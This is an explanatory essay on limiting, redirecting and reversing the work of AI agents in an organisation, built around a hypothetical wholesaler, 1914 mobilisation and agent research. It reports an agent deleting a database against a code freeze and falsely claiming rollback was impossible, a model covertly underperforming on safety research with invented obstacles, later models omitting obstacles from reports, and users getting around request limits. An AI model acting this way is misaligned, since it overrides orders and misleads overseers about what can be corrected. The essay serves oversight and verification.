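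In another experiment, agents began combining actions without any such encouragement. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, trained agents to operate a computer by clicking and typing, with a fixed number of steps for each task. The agents started with about one action per step and ended with 1.4 to 1.9, completing tasks in 33% to 45% fewer steps with no loss of performance. The researchers attribute this to the step limit, since agents that ran out of steps earned less reward, but they report no comparison without a limit. The agents combined predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but not actions whose results they needed to see first. An agent with the same habit might hesitate to put everything into one contract when it doesn't know how a supplier will respond.

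Agents can't combine their actions into fewer, larger ones when each action has a fixed size. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited a research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100, 30 or ten web searches per question, with one query in each. The agent averaged about 14 searches under the two looser limits and about eight under the tightest. Its accuracy was 12.6% with 100 searches allowed and 10.3% with ten. The tightest limit worked as a throttle should, reducing activity and somewhat reducing output.

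A limit on the number of actions doesn't necessarily make agents careful about when to use them. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models a stream of 60 maths problems of eight types and let them write three reusable scripts. Only three of the types came up often, so the best approach was to wait until a type had appeared twice before writing a script for it. In an equivalent game with coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 committed on first sight 4% of the time. When it had to write working scripts, it committed on first sight 99% of the time, and the other three leading models did so 88% to 100% of the time. But every model had the same allowance of three scripts, so the results don't show that a tighter limit makes agents commit earlier.

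Single requests to AI coding tools have grown. Cursor (2025), which makes an AI code editor, dropped its limit of 500 requests a month because the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. GitHub (2026) did the same for its assistant Copilot, explaining that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same amount. Requests grew largely because agents became able to work for longer, which would have happened under any pricing. But some users did try to fit more work into each request, using the agent to get around the limit. Glama's *Interactive Feedback MCP* describes an add-on that lets a model ask its user questions in the middle of a task, so that several rounds of work count as one request.

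No published experiment appears to have limited how often an AI agent can make purchases or sign agreements and then measured whether its deals got bigger. The example of the wholesaler's single contract is still only a hypothesis about how AI agents behave, though it would be easy to test.

### What a throttle should count

A throttle can limit the number of actions, their total volume, the size of the largest one, or the total commitment outstanding at any moment. Each of these limits leaves some other aspect of the activity unrestricted.

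| Limit | Example | What the wholesaler could still do on Monday | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 100 purchases a week | Sign one contract for $1 million or more | Make each purchase larger |
| Volume | $500,000 a week | Sign one contract for $500,000 | Sign a long contract, if only this week's payments count |
| Largest single action | $10,000 per purchase | Make 100 purchases of $10,000 | Split one deal into many linked purchases |
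| Outstanding commitment | $200,000 at any time | Commit $200,000 | Pay early, if payment takes a deal off the total |

A limit on volume deals with the wholesaler's tenfold purchases, but the principals have to define volume. A one-year contract for $10,000 a week counts as $10,000 if they measure this week's payments and $520,000 if they measure total value, and only total value shows how much the wholesaler has committed.

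An agent can get around a limit on the size of each action by splitting a large action into smaller ones, but agents don't always do this. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a simulated crime investigation, Claude Fable 5.1 asked for records on 168 phones through an interface that accepted at most 100 values at a time. When the interface rejected the request, the model asked about the 32 phones nearest the scene and never split the original request in two. This is one logged case, but it suggests that such a limit can also lead an agent to leave out work its principals wanted.

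The limit on outstanding commitment is the most useful for keeping a redirect possible. Each purchase counts at its full value from when the wholesaler places it until the goods have arrived and it has paid for them. The average amount outstanding therefore equals the rate of buying multiplied by the average time a purchase takes to complete. At $200,000 a day and two days per purchase, the wholesaler normally has $400,000 outstanding. A limit of $200,000 cuts its buying to an average of $100,000 a day. Switching to contracts that take ten days to complete would cut that further, to $20,000 a day. Cancelling a purchase frees up room under the limit, so this limit doesn't obstruct a reversal as a limit on messages to suppliers can.

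This limit has drawbacks. If $200,000 is already tied up in undelivered furniture when the principals ask for heaters, the wholesaler can't buy any until some furniture arrives or the principals raise the limit. Goods that have arrived no longer count toward the limit, even if the warehouse is full of chairs nobody wants. The principals would also have to say what happens if the wholesaler is already over the limit when they set it.

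The software has to count commitments before the agents make them. If two purchasing agents both see that $50,000 is left and both spend it, the wholesaler goes $50,000 over. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, avoids this for computing resources by reserving the most an action could use before it starts and correcting the figure afterwards. If nobody can tell how much the action used, the full reservation counts. The design also counts what each action uses against the limits of every agent above the one that took it, so a manager can't escape its limit by delegating. The wholesaler could likewise reserve a contract's full value before anyone signs it.

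Telling an agent about a limit isn't enough to enforce it. *To Call or Not to Call (2026)* found that models systematically exceeded a tool-use budget they had been told about. Software between the wholesaler and its suppliers would have to block purchases over the limit.

Principals can also combine limits. *From Debate to Equilibrium (2025)* describes working with a commercial AI service that restricts requests per minute, text per minute and the size of each request. For the wholesaler, a sensible pair of limits would be $200,000 outstanding and $10,000 per purchase. By Monday evening it could then have committed at most a fifth of its usual week's spending, and reaching that maximum would take at least 20 purchases.

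### How to detect consolidation

A principal who counts only purchases will miss consolidation, and one who also tracks their average or median size may miss it too. Here are four ways to spend $1 million in a week:

| Purchases | Average | Median | Largest as share of total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 of $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1% | 100 |
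| 99 of $100 and one of $990,100 | $10,000 | $100 | 99% | 1.02 |
| One of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 100% | 1 |

The third row has the same count and average as the second but the lowest median of any row, so a principal relying on the median might think purchases had shrunk. The difference is visible in the share of the largest purchase and in the effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Economists use the effective number to measure how concentrated a market is. It equals the ordinary count when all purchases are the same size and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates.

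Principals would also need to know some things these figures don't show: when the wholesaler had committed half its weekly spending, how long its contracts run and what it would cost to leave them. The wholesaler reaches the halfway point at about midday on Wednesday under steady buying, but at nine on Monday with the single contract.

These measurements mean little without a baseline. *E-Bench (2026)* tested agents on product tasks without a throttle and found that Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80 tool calls per turn and Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06, while some other models made at least four. A principal who first looked at one of those other models after imposing a throttle might wrongly conclude that the throttle had caused it to make so many calls per turn.

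The same restriction can also lead some models to make larger edits and others to make smaller ones. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents (2026)* compared coding agents that had specialised tools with agents that had only a command line. With only the command line, all four models returned less often to code they had already changed. The typical size of the largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54 for one model, fell from 26 to 13 and from 87 to 68 for two others, and barely changed for the fourth.

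A clear change after a throttle may have another cause. If a supplier introduces a bulk discount in the same week, the wholesaler's purchases will grow with or without the limit. Leaving one product line outside the throttle would help separate the effects of the discount and the limit, provided the discount also covers that line and the wholesaler can't move purchases between it and the throttled products.

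## Why does redirecting an organisation before reversing its work make reversal harder?

A redirected organisation keeps working, and its new work can use up or build on the very things its principals later want undone. This happens in four ways:

- New work comes to depend on old results, as when a firm sells goods it bought under the old plan.
- Customers, suppliers and other outsiders start to rely on the new plan.
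- The new plan uses the money, time or staff that a reversal would need.
- The people or agents in charge become attached to the new course.

The first three factors make a reversal more expensive or slower. Attachment makes decision-makers less willing to carry it out, even when it is still cheap.

### The price of 400 promises

By Wednesday evening the wholesaler has made its 600 purchases of garden furniture. Suppose the suppliers will cancel any purchase for a $10 fee until they deliver two weeks later, so that missed cancellation deadlines don't affect this example. Reversing all 600 would then cost $6,000.

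Instead of reversing them, the principals tell the wholesaler to stop buying furniture for shops and start fitting out café terraces for the winter. Each café needs heaters, which the wholesaler buys new, and tables and chairs, which it already has on order. Over the next five working days, it promises cafés the goods from 400 of the 600 purchases. If the principals now order a reversal, getting out of each of those 400 costs $150, made up of the supplier's $10 fee and $140 in compensation to the café. The other 200 still cost $10 each, so the bill is

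200 × $10 + 400 × $150 = $62,000

The reversal now costs more than ten times what it would have cost a week earlier. At 80 promises a day, each day of the new plan adds $11,200 to that cost. Principals with $20,000 to spend can no longer afford the whole reversal once the wholesaler promises its 101st purchase, on the second day.

The wholesaler did nothing wrong in obeying the redirect order. Obeying faster would have made things worse, because at 200 promises a day the bill would have reached $62,000 in two days. Even without promises to cafés, the new plan can block the reversal by using up cash. If the wholesaler spends nearly all its cash on heaters and has $2,000 left, it can afford to cancel only 200 purchases, even at $10 each.

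### Undoing an early step while keeping the later ones

Many programs let users undo commands only in reverse order. As Berlage explained in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994), this means a user can't remove an earlier command without also removing everything that followed it. A wholesaler that worked this way would have to give up its heaters to cancel its tables.

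Selective undo removes one command and keeps the rest. Berlage's version leaves the command history unchanged and runs a new command that reverses the old one in the current state. This doesn't always make sense. If a user colours a circle red and then deletes the circle, there is nothing left to change back.

Notation from classical planning shows when selective undo can work. Let *a* be the purchase of some tables, *b* a later action and *s*₀ the state before both. The wholesaler is now in state *b*[*a*[*s*₀]], and the principals want *b*[*s*₀], the state it would have reached with *b* alone. If *b* was buying heaters, the wholesaler can reach *b*[*s*₀] by cancelling the table purchase, because neither purchase depends on the other. But if *b* was delivering the tables to a café, *b*[*s*₀] doesn't exist, because *b* needs tables that only *a* supplied.

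The principals can then undo both steps, keep both, or possibly replace the first. If the wholesaler can buy similar furniture elsewhere for an extra $60 per purchase, it can cancel all 600 purchases and still keep its promises to the cafés. That costs 600 × $10 + 400 × $60 = $30,000, about half the cost of breaking those promises. Replacing the purchases helps if the principals object to the original suppliers, but not if they object to cafés having the furniture.

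### How one reversal spreads to others

A database has the same problem when one transaction reads data from another that hasn't finished. For example, one agent's transaction might record 40 tables as available. A second agent's transaction reads that figure and assigns 30 of them to a café, and a third reads the assignment and books a lorry. If the database aborts the first transaction, it has to abort the other two as well, because both depend on the 40 tables it recorded. Engineers call this a cascading abort. The amount of work to undo can grow quickly. If every piece of work feeds two more, undoing the first after three further rounds means undoing 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pieces.

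Databases usually prevent cascades by stopping transactions from reading each other's unfinished work. At a minimum, a well-designed database doesn't let a transaction finish before the ones it has read from, because it can't abort a transaction that has finished.

A firm can rarely make everyone wait that long. Sagas let other work run between their steps, so a compensating action has to deal with whatever others did in the meantime. On the day the wholesaler promises a café its tables, it could probably withdraw with an apology. A week later, the café's owner may have turned down another supplier, hired a waiter and taken bookings. Her loss now depends on decisions that aren't in the wholesaler's log, so an agent working only from the log can't estimate the compensation.

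A redirected organisation could follow the database's rule and treat its old work as provisional. The wholesaler would mark the furniture as unavailable until the principals decided whether to cancel it, and would base the new plan on other goods.

### What outsiders can keep

People who rely on an organisation's work sometimes gain legal rights that the organisation can't remove by changing its own records. In English law, a buyer who agreed to a contract because of a false statement can usually rescind it, so that both sides give back what they received. If a supplier sold the wholesaler pine tables as oak, the wholesaler could return them and recover its money. Once it has resold the tables to cafés that bought them in good faith, it can no longer return them, because they belong to the cafés. It can still claim damages from the supplier.

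Another rule protects people who have to return money they received. It comes from *Lipkin Gorman v. Karpnale Ltd* (1991), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Norman Cass, a partner in a firm of solicitors, could draw on its client account with his signature alone, and he gambled the money away at the Playboy Club in London. The firm sued the club. The judges recognised, for the first time in English law, that a recipient who has changed position in good faith may not have to repay everything. The club had already paid some of the money back to Cass as winnings, so the House of Lords awarded the firm £154,695, the club's net winnings from him.

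The test compares the injustice of making an innocent recipient repay with the injustice of denying the payer repayment. Canada's Supreme Court quoted the test in 2004, according to Alexi's *why is it unjust to allow restitution in cases like these*.

A redirect can give recipients a reason to change position. Suppose the wholesaler pays a café $3,000 by mistake and is then redirected to terraces. The café owner believes the money is hers and spends $2,000 of it on a party she would not otherwise have held, to launch her new terrace. If the principals then ask for the money back, they may get only $1,000, whereas they would probably have got all of it if they had asked before the redirect.

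Both rules protect people who acted in good faith, so the wholesaler can preserve much of its position by warning outsiders that a payment or sale might be reversed. An owner who knows that a payment may be a mistake can't spend it in good faith. A café that agrees to buy furniture on terms that let the wholesaler withdraw until Friday has no firm right to the furniture before then. Some cafés will refuse such terms and buy elsewhere, so the wholesaler will lose some sales by keeping reversal possible. These rules come from disputes between people and human-run firms, but they protect the outsider, so they should matter just as much when AI agents run the firm the outsider is dealing with.

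### Lock-in without legal rights

Outsiders can entrench a plan even if none of them has a contract. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* explains that a track gauge, for example, is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

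In an invented example of the model, half of the buyers think system A is worth $10 more than system B, and the other half think the opposite. Each earlier buyer of a system adds $1 to its value. At first, everyone buys the system they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth depending on who happens to arrive. If A gets more than ten buyers ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and from then on A's lead only grows, even if B is the better system.

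Each sale of A makes B harder to rescue. When A leads by 50 buyers, a government would have to offer a subsidy of more than $40 to win back even the people who naturally prefer B, and each further sale of A adds another dollar. Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that the outcome can be inefficient even when each individual choice is rational.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have objected that harmful lock-in is probably rare. If switching to B were worth more than it cost, somebody could profit by organising the switch, and if not, staying with A would be no mistake. They also argued that there was little good evidence for the most famous example, the supposed inferiority of the QWERTY keyboard.

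Their objection is useful to principals, because a reversal that has become expensive may no longer be worth ordering. It has less force when the people who would benefit from the reversal aren't the ones who would pay for it. A regulator might order the wholesaler to recall furniture for the sake of café customers, who can't practically pool their money to fund a recall. Arthur's model also describes a market with many independent buyers, so it applies to a single firm only insofar as the firm's customers and suppliers make its plan more valuable to one another.

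### Do decision-makers become attached to a new course?

Staw's classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), put 240 business students in charge of a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. Both groups then saw how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

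Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the experiment again with 400 people recruited online. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave much the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table shows how much of the $20 million went on average to the division that had received the first investment.

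| First choice made by | Result of that choice | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | $8.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Somebody else | Bad | $6.99 million | $5.18 million |
| The participant | Good | $11.49 million | $14.41 million |
| Somebody else | Good | $9.02 million | $14.19 million |

People gave more money to a division they had picked themselves, whether it had done well or badly, but a failing division still got less than half of the money. Part of the gap may not be due to attachment, since people who chose a division presumably thought better of it to begin with. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising project.

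The broader sunk-cost effect, in which people favour an option because they have already spent money on it, has better support. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for decisions about continuing a project, and larger in studies with a long delay between the first decision and the later one. If redirects work the same way, principals who wait months before ordering a reversal will meet more resistance than those who wait a day. However, the comparison of long and short delays is between different studies, and the results varied widely.

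Research on retracing one's steps comes closer to a reverse order. *Doubling-Back Aversion* (Cho and Critcher, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,524 people were reluctant to take a more efficient route if it meant undoing progress. In one study, 75% of people switched to an easier task when the researchers simply offered it, but only 25% did when the researchers described the switch as doubling back, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition*. The wording of an order could therefore matter. Managers who resist an order to "undo the terrace project" might accept one to "release the furniture to its suppliers", although nobody in these studies was following orders.

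Putting someone else in charge of the decision may also help. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on Commitment* that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders avoided the extra scrutiny by not downgrading risky borrowers, and then committed more to them. If an organisation brings in a new decision-maker whenever a project looks bad, its managers have a reason to report that it looks fine.

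### Attachment in AI agents

On its own, o4-mini behaved better than people. It gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had made the original choice. Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model discuss the decision. The copies escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. This would be a serious problem for a firm in which AI agents make decisions together, but the result needs replicating. The paper gives the same two figures as the groups' average allocations to one division, and reports an average of 48.7% across both groups. Since the groups were almost the same size, that average should be about 73%.

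In another test, the researchers told the model that it was an executive who had championed a division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. The model gave the failing division 69% of the money on average. This result may show only that the model can play such a character. Few firms would give a purchasing agent such personal details, but many give agents a role and a history.

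Another paper, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), reports that money already spent had essentially no effect on the choices of the model gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. It tested the model on twelve versions of a sunk-cost problem, with 160 trials of each. The problems stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, which makes the right answer easier to find than it would be in a real firm.

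Past work can hold agents back even when nobody tells them it was a mistake. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions they could answer only by linking four facts from a small set of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, and others with an equally long record of searches on unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right path.

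Eight of the nine models tested always switched after the unrelated record. The dead-end record made eight of the nine less likely to switch. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell from 87% to 23.5%, while Claude Opus 5's fell by 15 percentage points. Describing the searches as the agent's own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference.

That last result suggests that replacing the decision-maker may help less with agents than it did at the bank, because a new agent that reads its predecessor's notes could be held back just as much. Withholding the notes might help, but the new agent needs to know what the organisation did and why in order to reverse it. One compromise would be to give it a list of the purchases and promises, with the reasons for them, but leave out the old agent's plans.

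An agent can also persist with a plan out of neglect. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated company's finances. Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's records, ran forecasts that reinforced it for two years, and delayed raising money until the cash was almost gone. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position once and never again. A clear order to reverse would probably deal with neglect, because it would make the agent consider whether to continue with the plan.

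Findings about people are a poor guide to how models will behave here. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which included a game designed to study why people stick with goals they should abandon, concludes that models choose goals as people do only in exceptional cases. None of these experiments redirected an agent and then told it to reverse its earlier work. Dependence and reliance make reversal harder because of how contracts and shared work operate, whoever is in charge, but we can still only guess how large the attachment effect is in an AI-run organisation.

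### When it is better to redirect first

Redirecting first stops the old plan from doing more harm. If the wholesaler keeps buying furniture while the principals spend a day deciding which purchases to cancel, it makes another 200 purchases, which cost $2,000 to cancel. If the furniture is dangerous and the wholesaler is still sending it to shops, a day's delay could do far more harm.

Income from the new plan can also fund the reversal. Suppose the wholesaler can spare only $2,000, enough to cancel 200 purchases, but can earn $500 a day by selling heaters without touching the furniture. After eight days it has earned the $4,000 needed to cancel the other 400, with six days left before delivery. If its principals had insisted on finishing the reversal first, they would have run out of money after cancelling 200.

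Sometimes the redirect makes the reversal unnecessary. If the principals wanted to cancel the furniture because no shop would buy it, the 400 promises to cafés have solved most of the problem, and cancelling the remaining 200 purchases costs only $2,000. But the same promises have made things much worse if the principals wanted to cancel because the chairs collapse. Principals therefore need to know why they might want a reversal before they can tell whether a new plan will help.

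These considerations fit into a rough rule. Let *h* be the daily harm from leaving the old plan running, *g* the daily profit from the new plan, *e* the daily growth in the reversal bill under the new plan, and *p* the probability that the principals will eventually order the reversal. Redirecting first is better than settling the question of reversal first if

*h* + *g* > *p* × *e*

For the wholesaler, *h* is $2,000 and *e* is $11,200. If the full terrace plan earns $1,000 a day, redirecting first is the better choice as long as the chance of a reversal is below about 27%. If the wholesaler can pause its buying at no cost while the principals decide, *h* falls to zero and the threshold drops to about 9%. The rule assumes that the bill grows steadily. If a supplier's deadline is about to pass, or the new plan would use up something irreplaceable, a single day can cost far more than the average.

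The principals can also change *e*. They could tell the wholesaler to start on the terraces at once but not to promise anyone the old furniture until Friday. Selling only heaters would cut its profit from $1,000 a day to $500, and reversing the 600 purchases on Friday would still cost $6,000. Compared with an unrestricted redirect, this restriction is worthwhile if the chance of a reversal is more than about 4.5%.

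## How can principals tell whether an order has really become impossible?

Holding back the furniture until Friday helps only if the principals can find out then whether cancelling is still possible, and the wholesaler's agents know far more about that than the principals do. If the principals order the reversal and the agents answer that it is too late, the agents may be right, they may have misread a supplier's terms, or they may be lying because they want the purchases to stand. Even if it really is too late, the principals may not be able to tell whether the agents foreclosed the reversal by accident or on purpose.

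If principals believe a false claim that an order has become impossible, they give up a reversal that was still possible. Rejecting a true claim wastes time and goodwill on a hopeless attempt while other options expire. The evidence on these claims comes from the armies of 1914 and from single AI agents doing software work. Nobody seems to have studied such claims in an AI-run organisation.

### What the generals said in 1914

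In late July 1914 Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and Russia wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without drawing in Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally. One option was a partial mobilisation, which would call up only the thirteen corps meant for use against Austria-Hungary. Russia's senior officers advised against it. According to a first-person account in *Russian mobilization*, they held that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one, leaving Russia unable to defend its western frontiers if Germany then joined in.

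The officers may have been right, but they wanted a general mobilisation anyway, and events barely tested their claim. Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, which Berlin learned of on 29 July, and a general one the next day. We can infer little from a switch after one day about how much disruption a switch after a week would have caused.

Their argument also ignored what a general mobilisation would prevent. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, so the further Russia's mobilisation went, the more pressure Germany was under to attack. A partial mobilisation might have ruled out a general one, but a general one used up the time left for negotiation. When the Tsar agreed to general mobilisation, the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the chief of staff that he could now smash his telephone, so that the Tsar could not change his mind. Principals who hear that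 a small step would block a larger one should also ask what the larger one would block.

On 1 August the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the army east against Russia instead. Moltke replied that this was impossible because changing so large a deployment would throw the army into chaos. Hermann von Staab, who had run the general staff's railway division, took this answer as a slur on his officers and wrote a book after the war to refute it, according to Barbara Tuchman's account, reprinted by Weapons and Warfare. He argued that, with notice on 1 August, he could have moved four of the seven armies to the east by 15 August.

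Moltke and Staab were both experts, but Moltke had his plan to defend and Staab had his division's reputation. The general staff had revised an eastern plan every year until 1913, but a reader whose notes appear on the same site found that Staab's 85-page book argued in general terms and did not use the details of that plan. Nobody tested either claim, because the British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding and the Kaiser let the attack in the west go ahead.

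Both may have been right. The Kaiser's order, as Tuchman tells it, had no deadline and no minimum number of armies. Turning all seven armies round at once may have been impossible, even though four could have been moved in two weeks. A principal who is told that something can't be done should therefore ask how much could be done, by when, and what would be lost by doing it.

Principals can also ask which step has become impossible. That same night, Germany told Britain that it could no longer alter its advance towards the French border, but promised not to cross the border before seven in the evening on 3 August. The promise required no change of plan, since no crossing was due before then, but it shows that moving the troops to the border and sending them across it were separate steps. Even if nobody could turn the trains round, the Kaiser could have ordered the troops to stay on their own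 side of the border.

### Were the leaders trapped?

Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away from war but that military schedules dragged them forward. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about how far that is true. Trachtenberg, a historian, says such claims appeal partly because they let political leaders "off the hook". He accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded, but points out that the military threat had started the negotiation. Germany's chancellor pressed Austria-Hungary to accept a settlement only after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation.

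Dale Copeland replies in the same forum that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, so the exact sequence of mobilisations is a distraction. Zagare's game-theoretic analysis in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* supports Trachtenberg's doubts about an "inadvertent" war, without assuming especially malign German intentions. Zagare argues that Austria-Hungary and Germany went ahead because they believed Russia would stand aside.

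A century later, with the archives open, scholars still can't agree whether the men who said it was too late were unable to change course or unwilling to. Principals facing a deadline are unlikely to settle that question about their own agents. They should start by asking whether a supplier will still accept a cancellation, which is much easier to find out.

### The database that came back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held live data. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY quotes, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

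Lemkin asked publicly why the agent had lied. Fortune (2025) left open whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis called the answer a hallucination and said the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation first. Replit had an interest in calling it an honest error, though nothing in these accounts suggests the agent had a motive to lie. The fix suits an agent that doesn't know the answer, but it wouldn't stop an agent from concealing an answer it knew.

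Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company already had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack. The Stack also criticized Lemkin for taking the agent's word at all.

A false claim that an order has become impossible can come true if people believe it for long enough. According to Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a production database from the past seven days of history. A customer who wrongly accepted that the data was gone, then tried to restore it nine days later, would no longer be able to.

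Agents can also be too optimistic. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent thought it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist, which deleted them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files where it believed it had put them. An agent that is wrong about what it did will also be wrong about what it can undo, so Vanlightly argues that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage.

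### Obstacles that weren't there

Those agents are from 2025, but later models have also given false reasons for not finishing work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, found that the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary prerequisites and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

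Self-inflicted obstacles are harder for a principal to assess. If the wholesaler's agent reports that it has no login for a supplier, a quick check will confirm that. But the principals also need to know when the login disappeared and who gave it up, which they can learn only from a trustworthy log.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was being strategic. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious about safety research, although it could not rule out motives the model never expressed. Nobody in these cases had ordered a reversal, but a cautious agent might also find a request to cancel 200 contracts dubious and might respond in the same way.

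OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the company's own assessment, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Principals therefore also need to check an answer like "Yes, we can still cancel", preferably before they rely on it to postpone a decision.

### Writing the answer down in advance

Before giving any orders, principals can ask the agents to list what each one would rule out. For the wholesaler, one entry might read "After a halt that includes giving up logins, purchases can be cancelled only by phone, at ten calls an hour, and only within 24 hours of each purchase." If the agents say on Thursday morning that nothing can be cancelled, the principals can ask them what has changed since they wrote that entry.

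Making the list catches honest mistakes early, because somebody has to look up the suppliers' terms while there is still time to correct a misreading. The best entries are ones a person can run. Avinash Rajeev of PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks should go through a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" describing the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

A dishonest agent can falsify the list from the start by describing purchases as binding when they aren't. But it would have to do this without knowing which order was coming, and the principals can check a sample of the entries. If ten of 100 entries are false, checking ten at random has about a 67% chance of catching at least one. If only one entry is false, the chance is 10%, so an agent that falsifies a single entry probably won't be caught.

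Lists also go out of date. The wholesaler's list changes by the hour as cancellation windows close. The German general staff stopped revising its eastern plan in 1913, so the plan that might have provided an answer for the Kaiser in August 1914 was from the previous year.

### Letting somebody else try

One successful attempt disproves a claim that something can't be done, as Lemkin's rollback did. Similarly, IT之家 reported that an OpenAI researcher's project made no progress with Astra for several days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. A failed attempt by a second agent proves much less, because that agent may lack a login or the skill, or the first agent may have blocked the task in the meantime.

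An attempt is worth making if

*q* × *v* > *a*

where *q* is the chance that the claim is false, *v* is what the reversal would save and *a* is the cost of trying. Suppose a clerk costs $200 for the day and could cancel 80 purchases by phone, and that unwanted furniture loses half its $1,000 price. She would save $40,000, so the principals should have her try unless they are more than 99.5% sure that the agents are right. Moltke's case was very different. Sending armies east to see whether it worked could have produced the very chaos he predicted, with France mobilising in the west. The Kaiser could still have asked the railway division for its own opinion that evening, which would have cost him an hour or so.

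Whoever tries to undo the organisation's actions should know what they were, but not why the first agent thinks they can't be undone, because a record of dead ends can hinder a new agent, as it did in Xiao and Yu's experiments. That precaution guards against honest error. If the principals suspect deceit, they should also use a different model and keep it from communicating with the first, since two copies of the same model might both try to keep the purchases in place. Starting with a single purchase or a spare copy of the data is safer, because a botched restore can overwrite the only good backup.

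### Asking outsiders

Suppliers, banks and hosting companies keep records that the organisation's agents normally can't alter. A supplier's confirmation gives the time of a purchase and the terms for cancelling it, so principals can use it to catch an agent's honest mistakes as well as its lies. Outside information also exposed a false assurance in 1914. On 29 July, Sazonov solemnly assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Trachtenberg recounts that this was untrue and that the German army was already learning about Russia's preparations from its own intelligence.

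But outsiders have interests too. A supplier who wants to keep a sale may also say it's too late, so the written terms are better evidence than what he says on the phone. Outsiders can also be mistaken, as the Kaiser's ambassador was about Britain. And a general guide such as Replit's describes what the product can restore, but readers can't learn from it whether a particular customer's backup is intact.

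### Rehearsing on a copy

The principals can also test the reversal on a copy. For the wholesaler, that would mean restoring last night's backup to a spare machine and cancelling the 200 purchases in a simulation of the suppliers' systems. The test can reveal missing passwords, incomplete backups and scripts that don't run, without affecting any real contracts. Germany's railway officers did something like this every year, in war games where they had to divert traffic after telegrams reported cut lines and destroyed bridges. That gave Staab some grounds for confidence, though sending trains round a broken bridge is a much smaller job than moving four armies across the country.

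A simulated copy of the firm doesn't include the real people the firm deals with. The simulated suppliers will accept a cancellation if whoever built the simulation assumed they would, and a café owner who has already hired a waiter won't appear in it at all. A successful rehearsal is good evidence about the firm's own part of the job, but the principals still have to call a supplier to find out about the rest.

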